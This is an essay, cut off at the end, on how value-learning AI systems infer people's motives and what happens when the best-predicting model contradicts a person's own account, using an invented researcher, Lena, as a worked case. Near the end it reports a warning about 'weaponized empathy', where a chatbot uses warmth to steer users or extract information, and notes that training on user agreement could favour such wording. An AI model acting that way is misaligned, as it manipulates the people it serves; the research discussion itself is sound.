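# When a psychological model contradicts a person's self-understanding: what a value-learning AI should do

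## What a value learner infers, and how it can contradict the person

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values from behaviour, speech or other evidence, and acts on the result. Examples range from a service that picks films based on someone's viewing record to a more ambitious assistant that watches a user's screen for days and then decides which tasks to take over. Because such a system never observes values directly, it explains the person's choices and words with some psychological model and infers the values from that explanation.

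The explanation may include a motive that the person rejects. The system then has two candidate sets of values, those in the model that best predicts the person's behavior and those in the person's own account. Which to choose depends partly on evidence and partly on what it means for a person to value something.

In an invented example, Lena, a malaria researcher, has chosen 20 times between a project that would help more patients and one that would bring her more recognition. She chose the second project 14 times. Lena says she works for patients and not for status.

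### One record of choices, many descriptions

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behaviour. Most methods assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic errors, and a method that doesn't account for these will treat them as evidence of what the person wants.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair, (p, R). The reward function R represents the person's goal by scoring each action in each situation. The planner p represents how the person turns that goal into action, more or less rationally, and includes all their skill, forgetfulness and bias. The person's policy, π, specifies what they do in every situation. Applying p to R also gives a policy, and the pair is compatible with the person when the two policies match,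 or p(R) = π.

At least two sensible pairs fit Lena's choices. In the status pair, she values both patients and status, and chooses well. In the bias pair, she values only patients, but a bias draws her to visible projects. Suppose the less visible project would do h more good for patients, and the visible one would bring v more recognition. Under the status pair, R includes recognition with weight w, so Lena takes the visible project whenever w × v is greater than h. Under the bias pair, R includes only patients, but the planner inflates the apparent merit of the visible project by b × v, so she takes it whenever b × v is greater than h. If b equals w, the two conditions are identical, so both pairs yield the 14 choices and the 6, and predict the same choice in every future case of this kind.

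The two pairs imply different ways to help her. If the status pair is right, the 14 choices went well and an assistant should find her more projects like those. If the bias pair is right, all 14 were mistakes and the assistant should try to prevent the next one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly. Asking Lena does not help by itself either, since her answers are also behaviour. Her statement "I work for patients" may be another way of earning esteem under the status pair, or a sincere report under the bias pair.

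Economists have studied a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that choices alone do not determine a person's preferences, beliefs and patience, even when the person plans rationally. For a rational person, watching them in two sufficiently different environments partly solves the problem, because the observer can then recover their rewards up to a constant. This does not work for Lena if the observer does not know how she errs, because both pairs could also explain her behaviour in a second laboratory.

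### Why simplicity does not choose the pair

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a value learner can't solve this problem by preferring simple theories, as scientists do when choosing among the many theories that always fit their data. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard formal version of Occam's razor.

Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π, because a few short instructions are enough to construct them from it. In one, Lena wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual choices regardless. In another, her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds. In a third, she hates doing exactly what she does and always picks the action she hates most.

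Every sensible pair also has an absurd twin, because putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. In the status pair's twin, which is about as simple as the original, Lena wants patients to stay ill and herself to stay obscure, but fails at both.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, though Armstrong and Mindermann concede that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. They also conjecture that sensible pairs are markedly more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible pair has to record how strong each bias is and where it operates. For example, it has to capture why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. The negative conclusion does not depend on this conjecture, because even if sensible pairs were just as short,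 simplicity would not favor them over the absurd ones.

Simplicity also fails to decide between the two pairs of goal and planner that people would take seriously, because moving the weight on recognition from Lena's goal to her planner barely changes the length of the description. In practice, this is more worrying than the failure to rule out the pair in which she hates her patients, which nobody is likely to believe.

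### What people add when they read each other

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all day, and often agree. Armstrong's explanation is that they add normative assumptions to what they observe. A normative assumption is an assumption, not derivable from observation, about which of several equally predictive (p, R) pairs gives the person's values. His blog post *Normative assumptions* describes it as an extra adjustment to the probabilities of pairs that observation cannot separate. In his view, it is part of the definition of the person's reward, so we cannot ask whether it is correct, only whether it defines human values in a way that we find good on reflection. A commenter replied that this presupposes that there are no moral facts; a moral realist could hold that some normative assumptions are true.

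His worked example is regret. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, and professes to be happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret carry true information about rewards, it follows that the person prefers the sword. The person could still be someone who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and botches the lie. That explanation becomes more contrived if we also observe whether the person tries to get the sword, and a preference for simpler explanations then starts to help. The assumption about regret is still rough. People profess delight at a gift from a formal relative whether or not they like it, and another commenter imagined someone who regrets every choice, so that their regret would carry no information.

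Under this assumption, regret after Lena's 14 choices would favour the bias pair. The rival assumption that people mostly choose what they want would favour the status pair.

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong argues that such assumptions come from the way people interpret each other. Almost everyone agrees that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong argues that evolution gave different people much the same machinery for assessing others, and that they also use it on themselves. He turns this agreement into a normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what the other person prefers. He reconciles the impossibility proof with ordinary life by arguing that people can infer preferences from behaviour because they use assumptions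 that the proof left out.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, wants and feelings. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a piece of it into a value learner. Their program allowed for temptation by giving nearby rewards more weight than distant ones. When an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. As in Lena's case, the more frequent choice need not be the valued one. To check the approach, the researchers asked 120 people to explain similar walks past a doughnut shop, and temptation got the highest ratings. They justified this check on the grounds that people are expert at reading others in simple, familiar settings,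 which is also Armstrong's assumption.

People who share habits of interpretation can also share mistakes. A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* objected that what people take to be their goals may only be signals to others. If so, Lena and her colleagues could agree about her altruism and all be wrong. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

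### Language models as a source of folk psychology

A designer would once have had to program these habits by hand. Language models seem to pick them up in training, because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain one another's behavior.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, show what these habits contribute. Suppose a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Human observers attribute this choice to Brown's small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet, but the standard statistical model for learning preferences from paired choices treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. A language model, however, gives sensible reasons when asked why someone might have made a particular choice. The researchers collected such reasons, condensed them into a few dimensions, such as privacy or emotional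 depth, and restricted a preference model to those dimensions. This improved the model's predictions of unseen choices in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 participants.

Working systems already go further and infer motives. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, recorded volunteers' computer screens for at least four days and had language models connect scattered observations into statements about why people act as they do. In one of the paper's illustrations, Amy prefers a certain writing tool because it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic. Nine participants rated the statements from −3 to +3. Statements about motives averaged 1.30 for accuracy and plain descriptions of behaviour averaged 1.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. The statements about motives scored much higher for revealing something important about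 the person.

The folk psychology that such systems absorb can overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five language models predicted what a human participant would pick in 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions correlated only about 0.61 with the real choices. When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what the humans had done.

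Liu and colleagues tested how models interpret choices, using 47 decisions in which someone picks one bundle of sweets over others. The models ranked the decisions by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's ranking, and 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. People, too, interpret others as if they chose rationally, so the models matched people's inferences about others far better than they matched people's behaviour. Liu and colleagues propose treating alignment with human expectations and alignment with human behaviour as separate aims. Their gambles are abstract, and they had no human forecasts of the same gambles, so the study cannot show whether people would have predicted the choices any better than the models did.

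Assuming that Lena chooses rationally affects what an observer infers about her goal. On that assumption, the observer has to conclude that status is part of the goal, since nothing else explains the 14 choices. An observer who takes her at her word has to attribute those choices to a bias instead. Folk psychology includes both the habit of assuming rationality and the habit of taking people at their word, and it has no rule for ranking them.

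Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and some later work finds the same excess of rationality. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it imitate that person in 19 new studies. The imitations' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the participants' own, and "hyper-rationality" was one of five distortions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also describes imitations closer to the ideally rational agent of economics than to human decision-makers. But models do not always treat people as perfect reasoners. In the game experiments of *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), 21 of 28 models treated AI opponents as more rational than human ones.

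In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. They tested 1,648 people on six classic decision problems, after either a simple or a demanding conversation, and had models predict the answers. Given a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether a bias appeared in 9 of the 12 cases, while the newer GPT-5 did so in only 4. Where people did show a bias, GPT-4.1 often predicted one several times as large.

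*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, running 258 experiments on commonsense judgement with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Larger and newer models matched people's answers more closely, but progress was much slower than in mathematics or coding. On text, the best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers, while one half of the human participants accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half. The near-perfect agreement about sweets therefore does not generalise. A value learner that relies on a language model gets a usable but incomplete copy of folk psychology, which predicts individuals poorly.

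### When the better predictor contradicts the person

That weakness leaves room for a better model, and researchers now train models directly on records of human behaviour. People may not recognise the motives in such a model as their own. What follows if it predicts people better than folk psychology does, but attributes to them motives they reject?

Lena's own account, combined with the assumption that she chooses well, predicts that she will choose the patients' project all 20 times, and it is wrong 14 times. A model that includes a pull towards recognition will predict her choices better. If the model treats that pull as part of her goal, it conflicts with her account by attributing to her a hidden motive, meaning one that a model ascribes to a person but the person does not report. The better prediction is evidence that the pull exists, but it does not show whether the pull is one of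 her values, as in the status pair, or a bias that works against them.

Designers can use either of two standards to judge whether inferred values are right. Under the predictive standard, inferred values are right when they belong to the model that best predicts the person. If the best model of Lena includes status among her goals, then status is one of her values, whatever she says. Under the endorsement standard, inferred values are right when the person accepts them as their own. Designers then compare the values inferred for Lena with her endorsed account, which is the description of her motives and values that she accepts, at once or after reflection.

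Both standards are normative assumptions. The predictive standard needs a further assumption, because the status pair and the bias pair predict equally well, so accuracy alone can't determine where the model draws the line between goal and bias. The endorsement standard gives a person's considered assent an authority that the rest of their behaviour lacks. Zhao and colleagues already used this standard, if only for convenience, when they measured the accuracy of their inferred motives by how far the participants agreed with them.

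People can reject an attributed motive in two ways, and a value learner needs to tell them apart. In a denial, the person says they don't have the motive. Lena's statement is a denial if she means that a wish for status doesn't motivate her. Similarly, one of Zhao and colleagues' participants was presented with the claim that she drifts to social media and personal errands when she feels pressure at work, and she rated it inaccurate.

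A person disavows a motive when they admit having it but do not want it to count as one of their values. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The smoker does not dispute the craving, and a model that includes it may predict their daily smoking very well but still be wrong about what they value. If Lena said that she enjoys the recognition but wishes it did not affect her choice of projects, she would be disavowing the motive rather than denying it.

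Evidence about behaviour can count against a denial, because a denial is a claim about what motivates the person, but not against a disavowal. The smoker already agrees with the forecast that he will smoke, and a more accurate forecast would give him no reason to start valuing smoking.

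## Testing whether the hidden motive is really there

Before a value learner brings up status with Lena, it should check whether a wish for status plays any part in her choices. She could also have chosen the more visible project those 14 times because of a bias or random slips.

### Predicting a choice, giving a reason for it and explaining it

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, generating a believable rationale for it, and explaining it, which means identifying what actually produced or shaped it. Researchers often conflate the three. Accuracy on unseen choices is evidence of prediction, and readers' judgements of plausibility are evidence of a good rationale. Even together, they don't establish explanation, because an accurate predictor could pass its answer to a fluent text generator that has no information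 about the person, and the pair would do well on both measures.

By this measure, the accuracy ratings that Zhao and colleagues collected for the motives they inferred are evidence only that the rationales were good, because nobody tested whether the motives produced the behaviour.

One check Wang suggests is to change the outcome and see what happens to the explanation. Suppose a language model has read Lena's record and attributes one of the 14 choices to a love of recognition. The designer then tells it that she took the patients' project instead. If the model has a definite account of her motives, the new choice should be more surprising under that account. If it produces an equally confident story about compassion, it is fitting reasons to whatever outcome it is given.

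An explanation also needs a specific meaning before it can be tested. "Lena is driven by status" could mean that recognition is one of her goals, that she notices prominent projects first, or that she follows a rule such as taking whatever her head of department mentions. Each meaning requires different evidence. A record of what she reads before deciding would help test whether she notices prominent projects first. If the claim is that recognition is a goal, the obvious test is what she does when no recognition is on offer.

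### What Centaur predicts, and what its critics say is missing

The best-known attempt to predict human behaviour with a single model is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on 160 psychological experiments transcribed into text. This dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as picking between slot machines, remembering items and sorting objects into categories. Centaur learned to predict each response from the instructions and everything that had happened earlier in the session.

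The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these people's responses better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. It gave the response a person actually made a typical probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models (both figures are converted from the paper's log scores). It also predicted people better than the original Llama did on a familiar task with a new cover story, a slot-machine task with three arms instead of two, and logical reasoning, which the training data had left out.

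Critics object that none of this explains anything. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment, and even a version that behaved properly might teach psychologists little. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the lack of any mechanism. Any serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn that false pattern as easily as the true one, so its success with the true one doesn't explain why memory works as it does.

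In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it the "ascription fallacy" to conclude that a model works the way people do because it matches their behaviour. They nearly matched Centaur's accuracy on one of its main tasks using language models that had no training on the task and had only looked up a description of it. A value learner would commit the same fallacy if it concluded that Lena wants status just because adding status to its model improved the predictions.

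There is also some doubt about what information Centaur uses to predict people's answers. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur did best, replacing the instructions with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted people badly. Centaur did less well than with the true instructions, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. The paper concludes that Centaur relies on superficial cues, such as whether someone tends to repeat their last answer.

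In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) partly answer this objection. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed information from the text step by step in 27 experiments. Deleting the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by 16 per cent. Replacing both what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague placeholders made the predictions worse than chance. The models therefore use the content of the experiment and don't simply continue a pattern of key presses.

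Model size mattered little for predicting new participants in the same experiments. A model of 0.6 billion parameters matched a reproduction of Centaur on this test when it had a large enough set of trainable additions. The larger models did clearly better on 18 experiments from outside the training data. Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that predicting choices does not explain the process behind them. They recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable.

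These models would be a poor guide to Lena in any case. The Psych-101 data contain little social psychology and little about how individuals differ. Its successor, Psych-201, covers 208,021 people and often records their age, nationality, education or answers to questionnaires. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding these facts to the text hardly changed predictions of the individual's responses. It also reports that language models predict people slightly worse after the training that turns them into assistants, so a value learner built on a chat assistant would start from a weaker predictor. In one family of models, this loss has grown with each generation.

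The more basic difficulty, as Oh and Gobet point out, is that each participant appears in only one experiment. The claim about Lena is that she carries a motive from one situation to another, and such data cannot show whether someone does this.

A good predictor can still help find an explanation. In a case study by Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used a language model to generate a candidate rule, in which people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted the choices better than this rule did, so the researchers looked at the cases that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A weighted combination of the two considerations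 then predicted the choices as well as Centaur, and a reader could understand it. Similarly, a designer can look in Lena's 14 choices for whatever her own account leaves out.

### A motive is not an evolutionary function

The fullest popular case for hidden motives is *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), by the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson. They argue that in many areas of life, including conversation, art, charity, education, medicine and religion, the official purpose explains people's behaviour badly and a more selfish purpose explains it well. For instance, if donors mainly wanted to help, they would look for the charities that help most, but few do. People give more readily when others are watching, when a friend asks, and when the beneficiary is nearby or identifiable, and few give anonymously.

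Medicine gets the same treatment. In a large American experiment of the 1970s and 1980s, families with free care used considerably more of it than families who had to pay, yet on most measures they ended up no healthier. Simler and Hanson infer that much medical care serves to show that somebody cares. They grant that people have kinder motives too, but think these do less of the work than we like to believe. On their account, natural selection favoured brains that pursue self-interest without noticing it, because people who don't know their own motives are better at hiding them. (Theories of self-deception matter again when deciding how much a denial counts.)

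A value learner would reason in much the same way from Lena's record, comparing the official motive with a less flattering one and keeping whichever fits better. But the explanation that fits better may describe the function of a behaviour instead of the motive behind it. The function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve the behaviour. The motive is a state of the person that guides what they do now. Sexual desire has the function of reproduction, but a couple who use contraception are not secretly trying for a child.

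Compassion may likewise have spread because compassionate people attracted allies and respect. If so, status helps explain why there are people like Lena, who care about strangers with malaria, but it doesn't follow that she cares about them to gain status. Adding status to a model of her goals for that reason would confuse the origin of her concern with its aim.

Much of the book's evidence is about what a behavior achieves rather than what motivates it. For example, Simler and Hanson describe Arabian babblers, birds that compete to feed and guard one another and seem to gain rank by doing so. This could be true whatever a babbler wants. Other evidence shows that people pursue their stated goals badly, which a bias would also explain. Someone who gives to one child in a photograph and ignores a thousand others may want to help as many as possible but be bad at imagining large numbers.

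The finding that people give more when others watch is more useful, since it concerns what influences them at the time. But a response to an audience need not be a motive. People blush in front of others, for example, without doing it to get something. Someone with a motive looks for another way to satisfy it when the first is blocked. If Lena lost the credit for one project and then pressed for first authorship on the next, she would be pursuing recognition. The book is a good source of hypotheses about people in general, but we need evidence of this kind about Lena to tell whether one of them is true of her.

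### Removing the audience and the excuse

A single choice rarely identifies a motive. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses games in which one player chooses between two ways of paying themselves and a passive partner. The same choice could come from generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference. The researchers therefore varied the payments at random over 625 possible games, so that different motives would sometimes lead to different choices, and revised the probability of each set of motives after every choice. They also warn that if a model leaves out a motive, the effects of that motive will be attributed to the ones it includes. If a model has no term for altruism, for example, generous choices show up as a dislike of inequality. In a model of Lena that includes status but no biases, the effects of every bias would show up as a taste for status.

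Outside the laboratory, researchers can test for a hidden motive by changing people's circumstances. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning, some got a flyer on the door the day before with the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. People who enjoy giving should use the warning to be at home, while people who give because they dislike refusing should use it to avoid the visit.

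Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered this share by 9 per cent, and the flyer with the box lowered it by 23 per cent. Only the flyer with the box reduced giving, by 28 per cent for the hospital (from a base of 7 per cent of households) and by 40 per cent for the other charity (from a base of 5 per cent). Almost all of the drop was in gifts of up to $10. Busy people who merely wanted to avoid a conversation could have sent a cheque, but only one household in the study gave by post or online.

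DellaVigna and colleagues used these results and a companion experiment that paid people to answer surveys to estimate that refusing the hospital's fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing about $3.75. Half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter. The estimate for the box is based on rather few gifts. *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, the experiment's registry entry, lists only 1,070 households in that group, which implies a few dozen donors.

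The experiment separates wanting to give from disliking having to refuse. It was not designed to separate a wish to help from the pleasant feeling of having helped, or from a wish for prestige, and it concerns small extra gifts, not the causes that people support year after year. But a value learner could use the idea of letting people seek or avoid the encounter, for example by letting Lena decide whether her name appears on a project. We would expect her to choose to be named if she wants recognition, but she may be glad to work unnamed if she takes visible projects because it is awkward to turn down a powerful colleague.

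Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, varied whether participants had an excuse to be selfish, rather than whether they had an audience. In the basic game, a participant chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. Of 19 participants, 14 chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew that the first option paid them $6 and the second $5, but not which was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent did not. When the payoffs were in fact the same as in the basic game, only 6 of 16 participants chose the equal split. It seems that many people who would act fairly if they knew how their choice affected someone else prefer not to find out.

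Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, found the same pattern in a double-blind experiment, where not even the experimenter could connect a choice with a person. The pattern therefore doesn't require an outside audience, and participants may also be protecting their opinion of themselves. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, distinguish worry about one's image, a belief that the norm of fairness does not apply, and the expectation of guilt. Any of these could make a person fair when the facts are plain and selfish when they are hidden, so the experiments leave the motive open. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the first of these directly with 4,626 participants and found that concern for image accounts for much less of the avoidance than researchers usually assume.

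For Lena, the equivalent would be a button that shows how many patients each project would help. If she tends to choose the visible project without pressing the button, but chooses the other when the figures appear automatically, then not knowing the figures affected her choice. She might not have pressed it because she was busy, though, and Exley and Kessler's result is a reason not to assume she was avoiding the figures.

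Status raises a further problem because people tend to hide that they want it. *Status Is a Four-Letter Word* (Kim and Pettit, 2015) reported that people think they strive for status less than others do, and that they conceal the striving they do engage in. If Lena's colleagues admire modesty, she might choose the humble project when they are watching and the visible one when they are not. Removing the audience would then make her look more ambitious. It is safer to let the same people see her choose and remove only the credit she would get afterwards. The value learner should also count itself as part of the audience if Lena knows it is watching.

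### The Implicit Association Test as a warning

The Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, became a celebrated measure of things that people deny about themselves. It asks people to sort words and pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In the best-known version, they first use one key for white faces and pleasant words, and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. Then the pairings switch. People who are faster with the first arrangement get a score indicating an automatic preference for white people, whatever they say about their attitudes. Many people believed that these scores revealed real attitudes that questionnaires had missed.

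The scores predicted behaviour only weakly. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald et al., 2009) combined the available studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27 with behaviour and judgements. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald et al., 2013) looked at the studies of race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about 0.15, no better than that of simple questionnaires. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

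Intervention studies also gave little evidence that implicit tests measure a hidden motive. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*. Researchers had shifted people's scores on these tests, but there was little sign that their behaviour shifted as a result. If the scores measured a hidden cause of behaviour, changing them should have changed what people did.

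Defenders of the test reply that small effects add up over many people and many decisions. That may justify using the test to study a whole country's employers, but it doesn't justify telling one person what she secretly thinks. An indirect measure isn't shown to be right by the fact that it disagrees with what people say about themselves. A value learner's score for "status motivation" would have to predict what Lena does in situations that aren't in the learner's data, and predict it better than asking her would.

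### Lena's choices, with and without credit

Lena's 20 choices can be put to the test with a short calculation. Suppose first that she cares only about patients but often slips, because projects are hard to compare. On this model, she takes the more visible project with probability 0.4 each time. On the status model, which counts recognition among her goals, the probability is 0.7. Each visible choice is then 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely under the status model, and each of the others is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 times as likely. For 14 of the first and 6 of the second, the ratio is

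1.75¹⁴ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 39.

The record therefore favours the status model by about 39 to 1. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, which must be combined with how plausible each model was beforehand. An observer who had thought the patients-only model ten times as likely as the status model, perhaps because Lena once turned down a famous laboratory, would now favour the status model by about 4 to 1.

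The figure of 39 is also somewhat generous to the status model. The model's rate of 0.7 is exactly the rate at which Lena chose the visible project, so a designer who settled on it after seeing the record would have given the model the best possible fit. If the model instead treated every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. If one decision to join a prominent team led to several of the others, there are fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence. With only ten independent choices in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 6 to 1.

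Slips alone are still an unlikely explanation. Random slips could occur with a probability of at most 0.5, which would amount to choosing by coin toss, and even then the odds favor the status model by about 5 to 1.

Suppose instead that Lena is biased toward prominent projects because they are large, familiar and easy to picture, and that this makes them seem better for patients than they are. This bias model also gives each visible choice a probability of 0.7, so the ratio between it and the status model is 1.

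Separating the two explanations requires changing the situation. Suppose a funder offers Lena ten more pairs of projects, which differ in prominence as before, but will publish the results without any names. Because she has no public credit to gain, the status model predicts that she will choose the more prominent project with probability 0.4, the same as for someone who cares only about patients and sometimes makes mistakes. The bias model still predicts 0.7, because removing the names doesn't affect a bias towards prominent projects.

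| Model of Lena | Probability of the visible project, with public credit | Without public credit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients only, with random slips | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Status as a goal | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bias towards prominent projects | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bias set off by the prospect of credit | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Lena takes the visible project in four of the ten cases. The ratio of the status model to the prominence bias is now

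(0.4/0.7)⁴ × (0.6/0.3)⁶ ≈ 6.8.

So the new choices favour status over the bias by about 6.8 to 1. They don't help distinguish status from random slips, since both predict 0.4 here, but the first 20 choices already provide evidence on that. If the first three models in the table were initially equally plausible, and were the only possibilities, the status model would now have a probability of about 85 per cent. But ten choices is a small sample. One more visible choice among the ten would have cut the ratio from 6.8 to about 2, and a total of seven visible choices would have favoured the bias by about 6 to 1.

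Even this result does not show that Lena values status, because a bias can also depend on credit (last row of the table). The prospect of seeing her name on a project may make her overestimate how many patients it would help, even though she doesn't want the recognition and would correct the mistake if she noticed it. Without the credit, she would not make that mistake. This is the original bias pair, which matches the status pair with or without credit, so no number of anonymous projects can distinguish them.

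Recognition may also be a means to something else. Well-known researchers get more grants, and Lena may want the grants for her malaria work. In that case, she would lose interest in visible projects once they brought no credit, even if patients were all she cared about. One way to test this is to offer her recognition that brings no funding or influence, such as a prize at the end of her career. If she wanted that prize for its own sake, whether the wish should count among her values would still depend on which standard the designer applies. So far, the value learner can tell Lena only that credit seems to affect which projects she chooses.

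## Putting the inference to the person

Once the value learner has evidence that credit affects Lena's choices, it can ask her about it. She may know something that explains the pattern, such as a funder who insisted on a prominent partner, and only she can say whether she wants recognition to count among her values. But people agree with many false descriptions of themselves, so her agreement may be weak evidence that the inference is right. The question may also change how she sees her work.

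### What people said when an AI described their values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties text a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. The participants also filled in a standard psychological questionnaire. They read 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three descriptions measure each of 19 values. A language model then read each person's chats and rated the same descriptions on their behalf, giving a reason for each answer.

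The model matched the person's own answer exactly on 30.1 per cent of items and came within one point on 63.6 per cent. Rolling a die would match about 17 per cent of answers and come within one point on at most half. Across the 19 values, the model's scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. It tended to overestimate how much people valued directing their own lives and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data.

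Participants objected most to the model's inferences about protecting their public image and having power over others, the two values closest to Lena's case. One woman had written that she exists "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The model rated her 6 on wanting never to be shamed by anyone, but she had rated herself 3 and said she didn't much care what others thought. Another participant said that the shame he inflicts on himself is not a fear of public humiliation. A third enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react, and the model rated him 5 on wanting the power to make people do what he wants, though he had rated himself 2. They objected more to the motive the model inferred than to what it had detected.

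One participant shows how hard it is to interpret a person's agreement with a model's inference. He had given a 5 to the importance of a secure and stable country. The model gave it a 2 on the grounds that he didn't really think about it, but the subject had never come up in the chats. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues treat his change of mind as automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. But the same man said that a wish to be rich, which he had talked himself out of, "leaks through" in his chats, and he conceded that the model sometimes captured his views better than his own answers did. He may have been persuaded of something false in the first case and discovered something true in the second, but the study had no independent measure of his motives to check this against.

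In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred a chart of their values based on their own answers to one based on the model's. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. They formed that impression after reading many fluent explanations of themselves, and it doesn't show that the model was right about them.

Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses warmth and an apparent understanding of someone's values to steer them or to extract information. People have some practice noticing ulterior motives in each other, but a chatbot gives them few of the usual clues. Participants could read the model's reasoning and still not know whose interests it served. A value learner could come to do this without anyone intending it. If a company scores the system by how often users agree with its inferences, training will favour whatever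 wording gets agreement. Yun and colleagues recommend "friction", which means giving reasons against an inference as well as for it, showing uncertainty, linking to the evidence, and first asking what the person thinks.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to a wider range of inferences. They built a tool that read the exported chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users and inferred things they had not stated about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Nearly all participants rated 12 inferences each, six they had picked themselves and six the tool had scored as especially sensitive. Participants rated 77.2 per cent of the 215 inferences as accurate. Afterwards they reported feeling much more interested (4.33 out of 5 on average) than upset (1.67), though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at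 least one inference.

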